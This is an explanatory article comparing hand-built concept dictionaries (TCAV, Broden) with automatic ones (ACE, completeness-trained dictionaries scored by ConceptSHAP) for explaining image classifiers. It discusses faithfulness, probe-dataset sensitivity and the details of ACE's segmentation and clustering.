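# Hand-built and automatic concept dictionaries for explaining neural networks: ACE and ConceptSHAP compared

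## What a concept dictionary is and why its construction matters

A concept dictionary is the set of concepts that a concept-based method can use to explain a neural network's behaviour. Concepts are properties that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, wheels or the colour red. Concept-based methods attribute a prediction to these properties, whereas most methods in explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models produce their outputs, attribute it to raw inputs such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. People can build the dictionary by hand or an algorithm can extract it from data, and the choice affects what the explanation can contain.

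### Pixels and concepts

Inception-V3 is a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. When shown a photograph of a police van, it outputs a high score for the correct category, "police van". What was that score based on?

The usual pixel-level explanation is a saliency map. A common method computes, for each pixel, how much the police-van score would change if that pixel changed slightly, then highlights the influential pixels on the photograph. If the highlighted area covers the front wheel, the viewer knows where the influential pixels are but still has to guess whether the score depended on the round shape, the black rubber, the hubcap, or the edge between tyre and road. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes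 this as having the "where" without the "what". The map also covers only one photograph, so someone who wants to know how the network recognises police vans in general has to look through many maps and form an impression.

By contrast, a concept-level explanation of the same category describes the category as a whole, in words a non-specialist can check against common sense. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied their method, ACE, to Inception-V3 and found that the van's tyre and the police logo were important and that the asphalt under the van was not.

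How badly do people do with saliency maps? Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran an experiment on this. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong, so that a network could come to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Testing the networks on pictures without captions gave them an approximate right answer. They then showed saliency maps to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. (The workers saw only saliency maps, never concept scores, so the result counts against the maps more than it counts for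 concepts.)

### The model in two parts

Concept-based methods start by cutting the trained network in two at some internal layer. The first part, Φ, maps an input x to the numbers that the layer produces, which are called activations. The second part, h, maps those activations to class scores. The whole model f is one followed by the other:

f(x) = h(Φ(x))

Nothing about the network changes; this is only a way of writing it down. If the layer produces d numbers, then Φ(x) is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space, and every photograph lands somewhere in it. The analyst picks the layer. (The letters vary between papers. *FastCAV* (2025), a faster way of computing concept vectors, has g for the first part and h for the second, while Fel and colleagues have them the other way round.)

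A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name, such as a texture, an object part or a negative phrase in a film review. This is a working definition, and the literature has not agreed on a sharper one. Ghorbani and colleagues write that a precise definition "is not easy" and list desirable properties instead. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing usage into four types. Two matter for explaining a network that is already trained: "symbolic" concepts, which people define in advance, and "unsupervised concept bases", which are clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds. The other two, prototypes and textual concepts, occur in networks designed to be explainable from the start.

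A concept vector is a direction or a point in activation space that stands for one concept. Using one assumes, for example, that photographs containing a police logo have something in common after Φ has processed them, and that a single vector c can capture it. The dot product of Φ(x) with c then measures how strongly that layer registers the concept in x. The assumption could be wrong, because the network might encode "police logo" in a way that no single direction picks out. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, call the assumption common and leave open how to extend concept explanations to models such as decision trees, where it may not hold.

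The dictionary is the set of concept vectors c₁, …, cₘ used to express the explanation. In a hand-built dictionary, each vector has a name because someone chose the concept and collected labelled examples of it. An algorithm that builds a dictionary automatically returns unnamed vectors, and a person then tries to name each one, for example "tyre" or "asphalt", by looking at the image patches closest to it. Some vectors may remain unnamed because the person can't identify a concept in the patches.

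Suppose a police-van dictionary has entries for the tyre, the windscreen and the asphalt but none for the logo. The logo then cannot receive a score, however much the network depends on it. Its influence either disappears from the explanation or, arguably worse, is credited to another entry whose vector happens to point in a similar direction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise this problem about any fixed vocabulary of concepts. Such an omission is plausible. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the "basketball" category was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. An analyst listing concepts by hand would surely include the ball but could easily leave out the jerseys.

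Automatic extraction also misses some concepts, because an algorithm can find only the kinds it is designed to look for, such as patches of similar-looking pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that appear as groups of pixels and may miss more abstract ones.

### Two steps, and three ways of taking them

Fel and colleagues observe that all concept-based methods share two steps. They first obtain a dictionary of concepts, then score how important each concept is to the model's output. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so ACE's first step creates an entry for it. Only the second step shows that asphalt hardly matters to the classification. A concept in the dictionary is available for the explanation, but it may still get a score near zero.

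Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses a hand-built dictionary. The analyst collects pictures that show a concept, and a simple classifier trained on their activations gives the concept's vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of a category's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept.

ACE automates the first step. It cuts the photographs of one category into segments, clusters the segments that have similar activations, and treats each cluster as a concept. It uses the TCAV score unchanged for the second step, though Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score could be used instead.

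In *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) propose new methods for both discovering concepts and scoring their importance. Their discovery method trains the concept vectors so that the model can still make its predictions from the concepts alone. Completeness is their measure of how well this works. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, divides the dictionary's completeness among its concepts using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

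| Method | Obtaining the dictionary | Scoring the entries |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV (Kim and colleagues) | By hand, from labelled examples | TCAV score |
| ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) | Clustering of image segments | TCAV score |
| Yeh and colleagues | Training for completeness | ConceptSHAP |

The table's columns are more independent than they look. ConceptSHAP needs a set of concept vectors and a measure of completeness, but the vectors can come from any source. Researchers have run it on hand-built dictionaries in *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human labels for concepts such as food and service, and in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic texts. The completeness measure also works on hand-built dictionaries. Yeh and colleagues' 2022 overview suggests that an analyst who has labelled some concepts can compute their completeness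 and label more if it is low.

The name "ConceptSHAP" has two meanings in the literature. Its inventors use it only for the importance score, and the 2022 overview lists it beside the TCAV score, in a different section from the methods for discovering concepts. Many other authors use it for the entire method. Kumar and Ahuja describe "ConceptSHAP (C-SHAP)" as finding concept vectors, and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) does the same. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, describes ConceptSHAP as a variation on an older attribution method and says it "discovers concepts".

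Using one name for both the score and the learned dictionary can mislead a reader who is comparing results. On *CEBaB*, ConceptSHAP scores concepts that people chose, so a poor result there doesn't test the discovery method. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, a poor result for "C-SHAP" is about the dictionary that the discovery method learned. It is clearer to keep "ConceptSHAP" for the score and to call the learned dictionary a completeness-trained dictionary.

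### Faithful and understandable

A concept dictionary should have two quite different properties, faithfulness and understandability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model computes. Understandability means that people can recognise each entry and that different people would give it roughly the same name.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating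 faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

Understandable dictionary entries can make an explanation convincing even when it is wrong. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar give a hypothetical example in which a model's output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. The two species are equally common in the data, but nine in ten cats are white, while nine in ten dogs are black. An analyst builds a dictionary with an entry for "cat", which is easy to understand. Because most of the example cats are white, the vector for "cat" may end up close to the direction for "white", and the TCAV score for "cat" may be high. The analyst would then conclude that the model relies on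 cats, even though replacing a white cat with a white dog would leave the output unchanged and dyeing the cat black would change it.

A dictionary can also fail in the opposite way, by preserving the model's output perfectly while being useless to a person. Suppose an activation space has d dimensions and we fill a dictionary with d random directions, which will almost certainly be linearly independent. If these directions are the columns of a matrix C, the dot products of an image's activations with the entries are s = CᵀΦ(x), and inverting Cᵀ recovers the activations exactly: Φ(x) = (Cᵀ)⁻¹s. Passing these to h gives the same class scores as before. But the patches that score highest on any given entry might show unrelated things, such as a bumper, some sky and half a policeman.

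The completeness measure in Yeh and colleagues' 2019 paper depends only on the space that the concept vectors span, so many different sets of vectors tie for the best score. Most of these sets are presumably meaningless to people, so the training objective includes additional terms that favour interpretable concepts.

A hand-built dictionary is mostly understandable because people chose its entries, so the main concern is whether it is faithful to the model. Training for completeness starts with the model's predictions and then has to adjust the vectors to represent something people can recognise. ACE is somewhere in between. Its segments are pieces of real photographs, and those in the same cluster are meant to look alike to people, but the clustering step doesn't check whether the category's score depends on them.

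Understandability is relatively easy to test, because researchers can show people the entries and ask whether they understand them. Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Using their own proxy, Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually compelling automatic dictionaries are not faithful.

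### Where the methods came from

The later of the three methods build on the earlier ones, and Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, co-wrote all three papers. The TCAV paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at ICML in 2018. It closes by suggesting future work on identifying concepts automatically. ACE did this in 2019, arguing that people who choose which concepts to ask a model about might not choose the right ones. Yeh and colleagues posted their preprint the same year and published a substantially revised version at NeurIPS in 2020. They were responding to a gap in both TCAV and ACE: each concept in a set can be important to a category without the whole set being enough to account for the prediction. The basic scheme is still in use. *ConEx* (October 2026) automatically discovers concepts for each class, computes a vector for each concept, and uses the vectors to draw saliency maps.

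## Dictionaries built by hand from labelled examples

The method that Kim and colleagues introduced with TCAV is still a standard way to turn a person's idea into a concept vector. The vector depends heavily on which images the person supplies.

### Training a concept vector

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the concept, here "striped".
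2. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and a batch of random photographs as counterexamples.
3. Run both sets through the first part of the network, Φ, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, on the side of the striped examples. This is the concept vector.

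A linear classifier computes w·a + b for an activation vector a and labels a as "striped" when the result is positive. The decision boundary is the set of points where w·a + b = 0. If a and a′ both lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing w by its length gives the concept vector, which the analyst can use to compute the TCAV score of "striped" for zebras.

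The analyst doesn't retrain the network, and the concept need not be one of its categories or appear in its training data. A few examples can be enough. To study the category "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. They found that "arms" was the most important concept, which fits an earlier finding that a network's synthesised picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

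The vector's meaning also depends on the counterexamples. If the analyst uses pictures of dots and meshes instead of random photographs, the vector stands for whatever distinguishes stripes from those other textures. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the choice of counterexamples could substantially change what a vector meant in a skin-cancer application. They also showed that vectors for the same concept at two different layers generally don't have equivalent effects on the network, and they recommend computing vectors at several layers.

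Even a meaningless set of pictures will produce a vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent effect. This test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras at a layer where its score had been high. But the positive examples stay the same in every run. If most of the striped photographs show outdoor scenes, all 500 vectors may partly represent "outdoors", and the test won't detect this.

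### Broden

Many researchers take their examples from an existing collection, usually Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it in *Network Dissection* (2017) for a method that attaches concept labels to individual neurons. It merges four datasets: ADE20k, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its creators list five because they count two sets of Pascal labels separately. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports that Broden has over 60,000 images. The longer account in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts 1,197 concepts, each with at least ten examples.

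The labels cover colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of them apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

Broden saves a lot of work, but its vocabulary consists of the concepts already labelled in its source datasets, none of which were chosen with a particular network in mind.

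### The same concept from different photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much explanations depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. They explained one network twice, taking concepts first from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then from Pascal (10,103 images). The network was a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset. The network and the explanation methods stayed the same, so any large difference between the explanations had to come from the probe dataset.

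They trained TCAV vectors for 32 concepts reasonably common in the combined data. The classifiers did well, with an average AUC (the probability of ranking a random image with the concept above a random image without it) of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 (0.087 in the paper's table), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". The layer produces 512 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. So the two "rock" vectors were about as unrelated as two random directions, even though each picked out rocks in its own dataset.

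Labels for individual neurons also changed with the dataset. Network Dissection labels a neuron by comparing regions of strong activation with the outlines of labelled concepts. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the method keeps the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations and assigns a label if the two regions' overlap exceeds 4% of their combined area. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with each dataset and found that 60 received very different labels (their appendix counts 69). Neuron 239 got the label "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things can explain only a few of these mismatches, because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their labels.

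They also tried a simple explanation, a regression that predicts the network's output from the concept labels of each image. For a hockey arena, the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

The two collections contain different kinds of photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Neither collection matches Places365 well. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer had the same features as the original, but it agreed with the original on only 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation restricted to named concepts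 will presumably do no better.

They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit this is hard because few large datasets have concept labels. They tested TCAV on only one network, so the figure of 0.078 may not hold for others.

### Why accurate classifiers can disagree

Two classifiers can both find rocks even when their vectors are nearly perpendicular. For example, suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and a rock adds 1 to the first and doesn't change the second. The true direction for "rock" is then (1, 0). Let t be 1 if the photograph contains a rock and 0 if it doesn't.

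In dataset A, the photographs also vary in brightness, which adds the same amount u to both numbers, so the activations are (t + u, u). If u varies a lot, the first number alone is a poor predictor of whether there is a rock. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly t, so the classifier learns the vector (1, −1).

In dataset B, brightness is constant but vegetation varies, which raises the first number by v and lowers the second by v. The activations are (t + v, −v). They sum to t, so the classifier learns (1, 1).

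Each classifier is perfect on its own dataset, but the dot product of their vectors is 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular. This difference can make an importance score misleading. Suppose a category's score is the second number, which rocks don't affect. A step along (1, −1) lowers that score for every image, so the TCAV score is 0. A step along (1, 1) raises it for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. One analyst would wrongly conclude that rocks count against the category, and the other would wrongly conclude that they count strongly in its favour.

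Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call nuisance signals of this kind distractors. They built a two-dimensional model to ignore the concept, and found that its measured sensitivity to the concept changed as they rotated the distractor. They propose dropping the classifier and subtracting the average activation of the counterexamples from that of the concept examples. In the example above, this gives (1, 0) in both datasets, as long as photographs with and without rocks are equally bright and leafy on average.

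They then tested the remedy on real networks, using images in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The resulting change in activations gave the true direction. At every convolutional layer of the network they examined most closely, and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was. In the same tests, the classifier's vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so a more accurate classifier can give a worse concept vector.

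Too few examples can also leave the direction undetermined. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 Broden objects with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. The activation space had so many dimensions that every classifier fitted its training images perfectly. Many different boundaries can achieve a perfect fit, and details such as the optimisation algorithm determine which one the analyst gets. This probably explains less of Ramaswamy and colleagues' result, since they had thousands of training images for a 512-dimensional layer.

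The hardest problem is a background that regularly appears with the concept. If most photographs of rocks also show the sea, subtracting averages doesn't help, because the average rock photograph has sea in it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on such backgrounds. They trained a classifier for "horse", collected horseless photographs that it wrongly classified as horses, and used these as the positive examples for a second classifier, which was trained without any photographs of horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The vectors from the two kinds of classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

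Some of that overlap is expected, because the original classifier picked the second one's examples. The mistakes for "horse" may also include animals with horse-like shapes, which even a good horse vector should match to some extent. Still, the visualisations suggest that the vectors relied on background. The "car" vector responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Where object outlines were available, training the vector to match them reduced this reliance.

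### Stability from run to run

The random counterexamples add noise on top of these systematic errors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next with the same network and concept examples. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models agree with this result.

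The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, hardly fell as N grew in most of their settings. The score only counts how many images have a positive response to the concept, and a tiny change in the vector can turn a response near zero from positive to negative, however precise the vector has become. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting the random photographs into several batches of modest size and averaging their scores. The variance then falls in proportion to the number of batches. If the analyst needs the vector itself, for instance to steer the network's behaviour, they recommend one large batch and the difference of averages, which gave the most stable vectors for the computing time.

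As N grows, the vector converges to a limit that still depends on the concept examples, so a stable vector is not necessarily correct. Two analysts, one using photographs from Pascal and the other using photographs from ADE20k, could each get a stable vector for "rock", but the two vectors could point in different directions.

### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" is doubtful if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms, because the explanation suggests that the network detects the bed and infers the bedroom from it. To compare how well concepts and scenes can be detected, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on a network's features and compared their performance with the scene network's performance on its own categories. They used normalised average precision, a measure of ranking quality that adjusts for how common each label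 is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider for a dataset of bird photographs, at 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for the species.

The explanations did not favour the easier concepts either. An existing method writes each prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors. For each of ten random scene categories, the five most important concepts according to this method included at least one that was harder to learn than the category itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%. The network may well be responding to something else that tends to occur in bathrooms, which the "screen door" vector partly captures.

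The comparison somewhat favours the scene categories. The whole network had been trained on them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features, sometimes trained with barely more than ten positive examples. But a hand-built dictionary has the same limitations, so the warning still applies to it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 online workers and gave each one either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images with no concepts. Workers in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface used their answers to compute a score for each of four categories. All the workers then guessed which category the network had chosen.

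| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts in front of them. Longer lists didn't help people predict the network's output, and even the short lists helped only slightly more than the example images. After seeing how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts each matched the network's output, 82% of the workers chose the one with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose the one with 64.

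The paper recommends staying under 32 concepts, though its options include nothing between 32 and 64, and the workers knew little about machine learning. A developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list. The limit also concerns what a person has to read, so an analyst can keep all 1,197 Broden concepts in the dictionary and show only the few with the highest scores, though this leaves out whatever the others contribute.

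### When to build by hand

The best reason to build a dictionary by hand is to test a specific suspicion. Kim and colleagues tested whether two widely used image classifiers were sensitive to gender and race, even though the networks weren't trained to classify either. They found that "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", and they confirmed an earlier observation that "ping-pong ball" was linked to a particular race. An automatic dictionary can be used for such a test only if the algorithm finds the relevant concept. If it doesn't, the analyst can't tell whether the network is insensitive to gender or the algorithm missed the concept.

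Building a dictionary by hand also lets experts ask about a network in their own vocabulary. Kim and colleagues used doctors' diagnostic concepts to examine a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score for grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. If the concepts had been unnamed clusters of image patches, she would first have had to work out what each cluster was.

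These results depend on how well the vectors represent their concepts. If the photographs for "female" mostly show kitchens, a high score for "apron" is weak evidence about gender. An easy check is to sort unrelated pictures by their similarity to the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector apparently represented suits or ties.

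Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that researchers rarely make such checks on hand-built vectors. Researchers have to examine an automatically discovered vector closely to name it, but they can easily assume that a hand-built vector's name is right. This confirmation bias can also affect which concepts they choose, since people tend to test what they already suspect. Nothing in the procedure would prompt an analyst to add the concept of basketball players' jerseys, which ACE found. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no hand-built set of concepts can cover every human concept.

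Building a dictionary by hand is also laborious, because every new concept needs its own examples, and in a field like medicine an expert may have to label them.

### Letting generative models supply the examples

Generative models can replace much of that labour. Some methods use no pictures and derive a concept vector from a written description, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Others use an image generator to make the examples. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the generated pictures work in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They put 41 concept names into fixed prompts, had three image generators each make 200 pictures per concept, and compared the resulting vectors with vectors from real photographs in four image classifiers. The two generators that ran on their own computer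 took five to ten minutes per concept.

The average cosine similarity between the generated and real versions of a concept was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. Similarity varied widely between concepts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had the highest average of the three generators, it was 0.87 for "honeycombed" but only 0.28 for "cast iron". These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.078 between ADE20k and Pascal, because the networks, layers and ways of computing the vectors were different, and here both versions of a concept shared the same counterexamples.

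The generated pictures were also less varied. Two vectors from separate batches of generated pictures were more similar than two vectors from separate batches of real photographs. An analyst who checked only for stability would therefore prefer the generated pictures, even though they show less of the concept's real-world variety.

Astolfi and colleagues then removed the concept from photographs of a related category, such as grass from pictures of golf balls, and measured how far the concept's importance fell. The average drop was 0.031 with vectors from real photographs and between 0.013 and 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. These drops are small and vary a lot between cases, but the vectors from generated photographs seem to be only about half as sensitive to the removal.

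Generated examples mostly remove the work of labelling. They also make it practical to test more concepts, which lowers the risk of omitting an important one, but someone still has to think of "jersey" before a generator can draw it. A language model could suggest more concepts for basketball photographs, but its suggestions would come from what people write about basketball, and the network may be using something that nobody writes about. Confirmation bias could even get worse, because a picture made from the prompt "striped" will probably look the way the analyst expects stripes to look.

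## How ACE builds a dictionary by clustering image segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) builds its dictionary from 50 photographs of one category, without labelled examples of any concept. Each step, from segmenting the photographs to ranking the clusters, can lose or distort concepts.

### Three aims

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each concept to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if an example of it, such as a patch of striped fur rather than a single pixel, makes sense on its own and different people understand it similarly. A concept is coherent if its examples look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. It is important for a category if the network can't correctly classify that category's images without it.

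Meaningfulness and coherency are forms of understandability, and only importance concerns what the network does.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the ACE paper, called the paper's aims "ill-defined". The reviewer pointed out that cars are a meaningful concept even though two cars can look very different, and that the same is true of people, chairs and phones. This matters for the dictionary because an algorithm that groups image segments by visual similarity will tend to produce entries for textures and parts, and it may split "car" into several entries or miss it.

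### Cutting the photographs into superpixels

ACE first divides each photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similarly coloured pixels. It uses SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm that Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*.

To divide an image of N pixels into k superpixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k). Each centre has a position and a colour. Every pixel then joins the nearby centre with the smallest distance

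D = √(d_c² + m²(d_s/S)²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the image, and m sets how much position counts compared with colour. Each centre then moves to the average position and colour of its pixels. The two steps repeat, usually ten times, and a final pass attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel. With the default m = 10, being half a grid spacing away from a centre counts as much as a colour difference of 5 units. A lower m gives ragged superpixels that follow edges closely, and a higher m gives compact ones.

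SLIC is fast because it compares each cluster centre only with pixels in a small window around it. In Achanta and colleagues' tests, it took 0.36 seconds on a 320 × 240 image, while the slowest other method took almost three minutes.

ACE runs SLIC three times on every photograph, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments. The 15-segment run is meant to capture whole objects, the 50-segment run parts, and the 80-segment run textures and colours. The table below gives the average segment sizes for an image of 300 × 300 pixels. Its last column shows how much a roughly square segment must be enlarged in each direction to fill the frame, which matters in the next step.

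| Segments per image | Share of the image | Grid spacing | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7% | 77 pixels | 3.9 times |
| 50 | 2.0% | 42 pixels | 7.1 times |
| 80 | 1.25% | 34 pixels | 8.9 times |

The three cuts give 145 overlapping segments per photograph, so 50 photographs give 7,250.

This step confines ACE to concepts that are patches of pixels, which rules out, for example, the number of players on the court or the position of the wheels under the van. The network also has no say in where the cuts fall, because SLIC uses only colour and position. It could merge a white van door with a white wall behind it. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that some segments will be meaningless or will mix several things. They considered neural networks that segment images by meaning, but these were slower and most couldn't cut the same image at several resolutions. (Later methods do use newer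 segmentation models.)

### Making the segments fit the network

Inception-V3 accepts only images of a fixed size, and superpixels are small and irregularly shaped. ACE therefore surrounds each one with uniform grey and enlarges it to the full input size without preserving its proportions. The grey has a pixel value of 117.5, which the network's preprocessing turns into zero.

Enlargement can be useful. In one of Ghorbani and colleagues' examples, two car windows ended up in the same concept although one was twice as big. But it also erases any concept that depends on size. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, give the case of factory quality control, where the camera stays at a fixed distance and a hole in a metal part can be normal or a defect depending on its size. ACE removes that difference by stretching every hole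 to fill the frame. They also object to cutting along edges, because a bend or an edge is often the feature that matters, and the cut removes its surroundings. Their method cuts square patches and tiles each one to fill the image without resizing it.

The grey border causes a different problem. Although its input value is zero, it is still part of the image, and the network may respond to the sharp outline of a tyre against the grey as well as to the rubber. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists bias from the fill colour among ACE's weaknesses. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) also warns that many supposedly neutral colours are not neutral to a network.

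Ghorbani and colleagues agreed in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers that rescaling could add noise in some settings. They cited earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers tolerate changes in proportions fairly well, and reported that ACE did too. This somewhat eases the concern about squashed segments, but it doesn't address the grey border or the loss of each segment's original size.

### Grouping by the network's own sense of similarity

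ACE passes each padded segment through the first part of the network, Φ, and records the activations at the layer "mixed_8". It treats two segments as similar if the Euclidean distance between their activations is small. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and found that earlier ones were better at matching textures and colours, later ones were better at matching objects, and "mixed_8" gave the best compromise.

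The method then groups the 7,250 segments with k-means, the procedure SLIC adapts for pixels. It starts with 25 centres in activation space, then repeatedly assigns each segment to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its segments. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms, including affinity propagation, which typically returned 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge. K-means gave better results.

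ACE clusters image segments by how similarly one layer of the network being explained represents them. This is partly an advantage for faithfulness, because the clusters reflect the network's own representations. But it can make the concepts harder to understand, because segments the network represents similarly may not look similar to people. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the few incoherent concepts they found.

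The distance also treats every activation equally, whether or not it affects the class score. K-means may therefore separate two segments because they differ a lot in activations that the rest of the network, h, does not use to compute the score for "basketball". It may also group two segments that differ only in one activation, even if the score depends heavily on that activation.

### Throwing most of the segments away

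From each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre and discards the rest. With 25 clusters, it keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or about 14%. This is meant to remove meaningless segments and those that belong to another concept. Many of the discarded segments are probably just further examples of a concept that ACE keeps, but Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE never measures how much information this loses.

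ACE also drops whole clusters that are too rare. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs, so at least 26.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, so at least 13, and it has more than 50 segments.
- It has more than 100 segments.

(The paper describes the trimming to 40 segments first. A trimmed cluster could never meet the second or third condition, so the sizes presumably refer to the clusters before trimming.)

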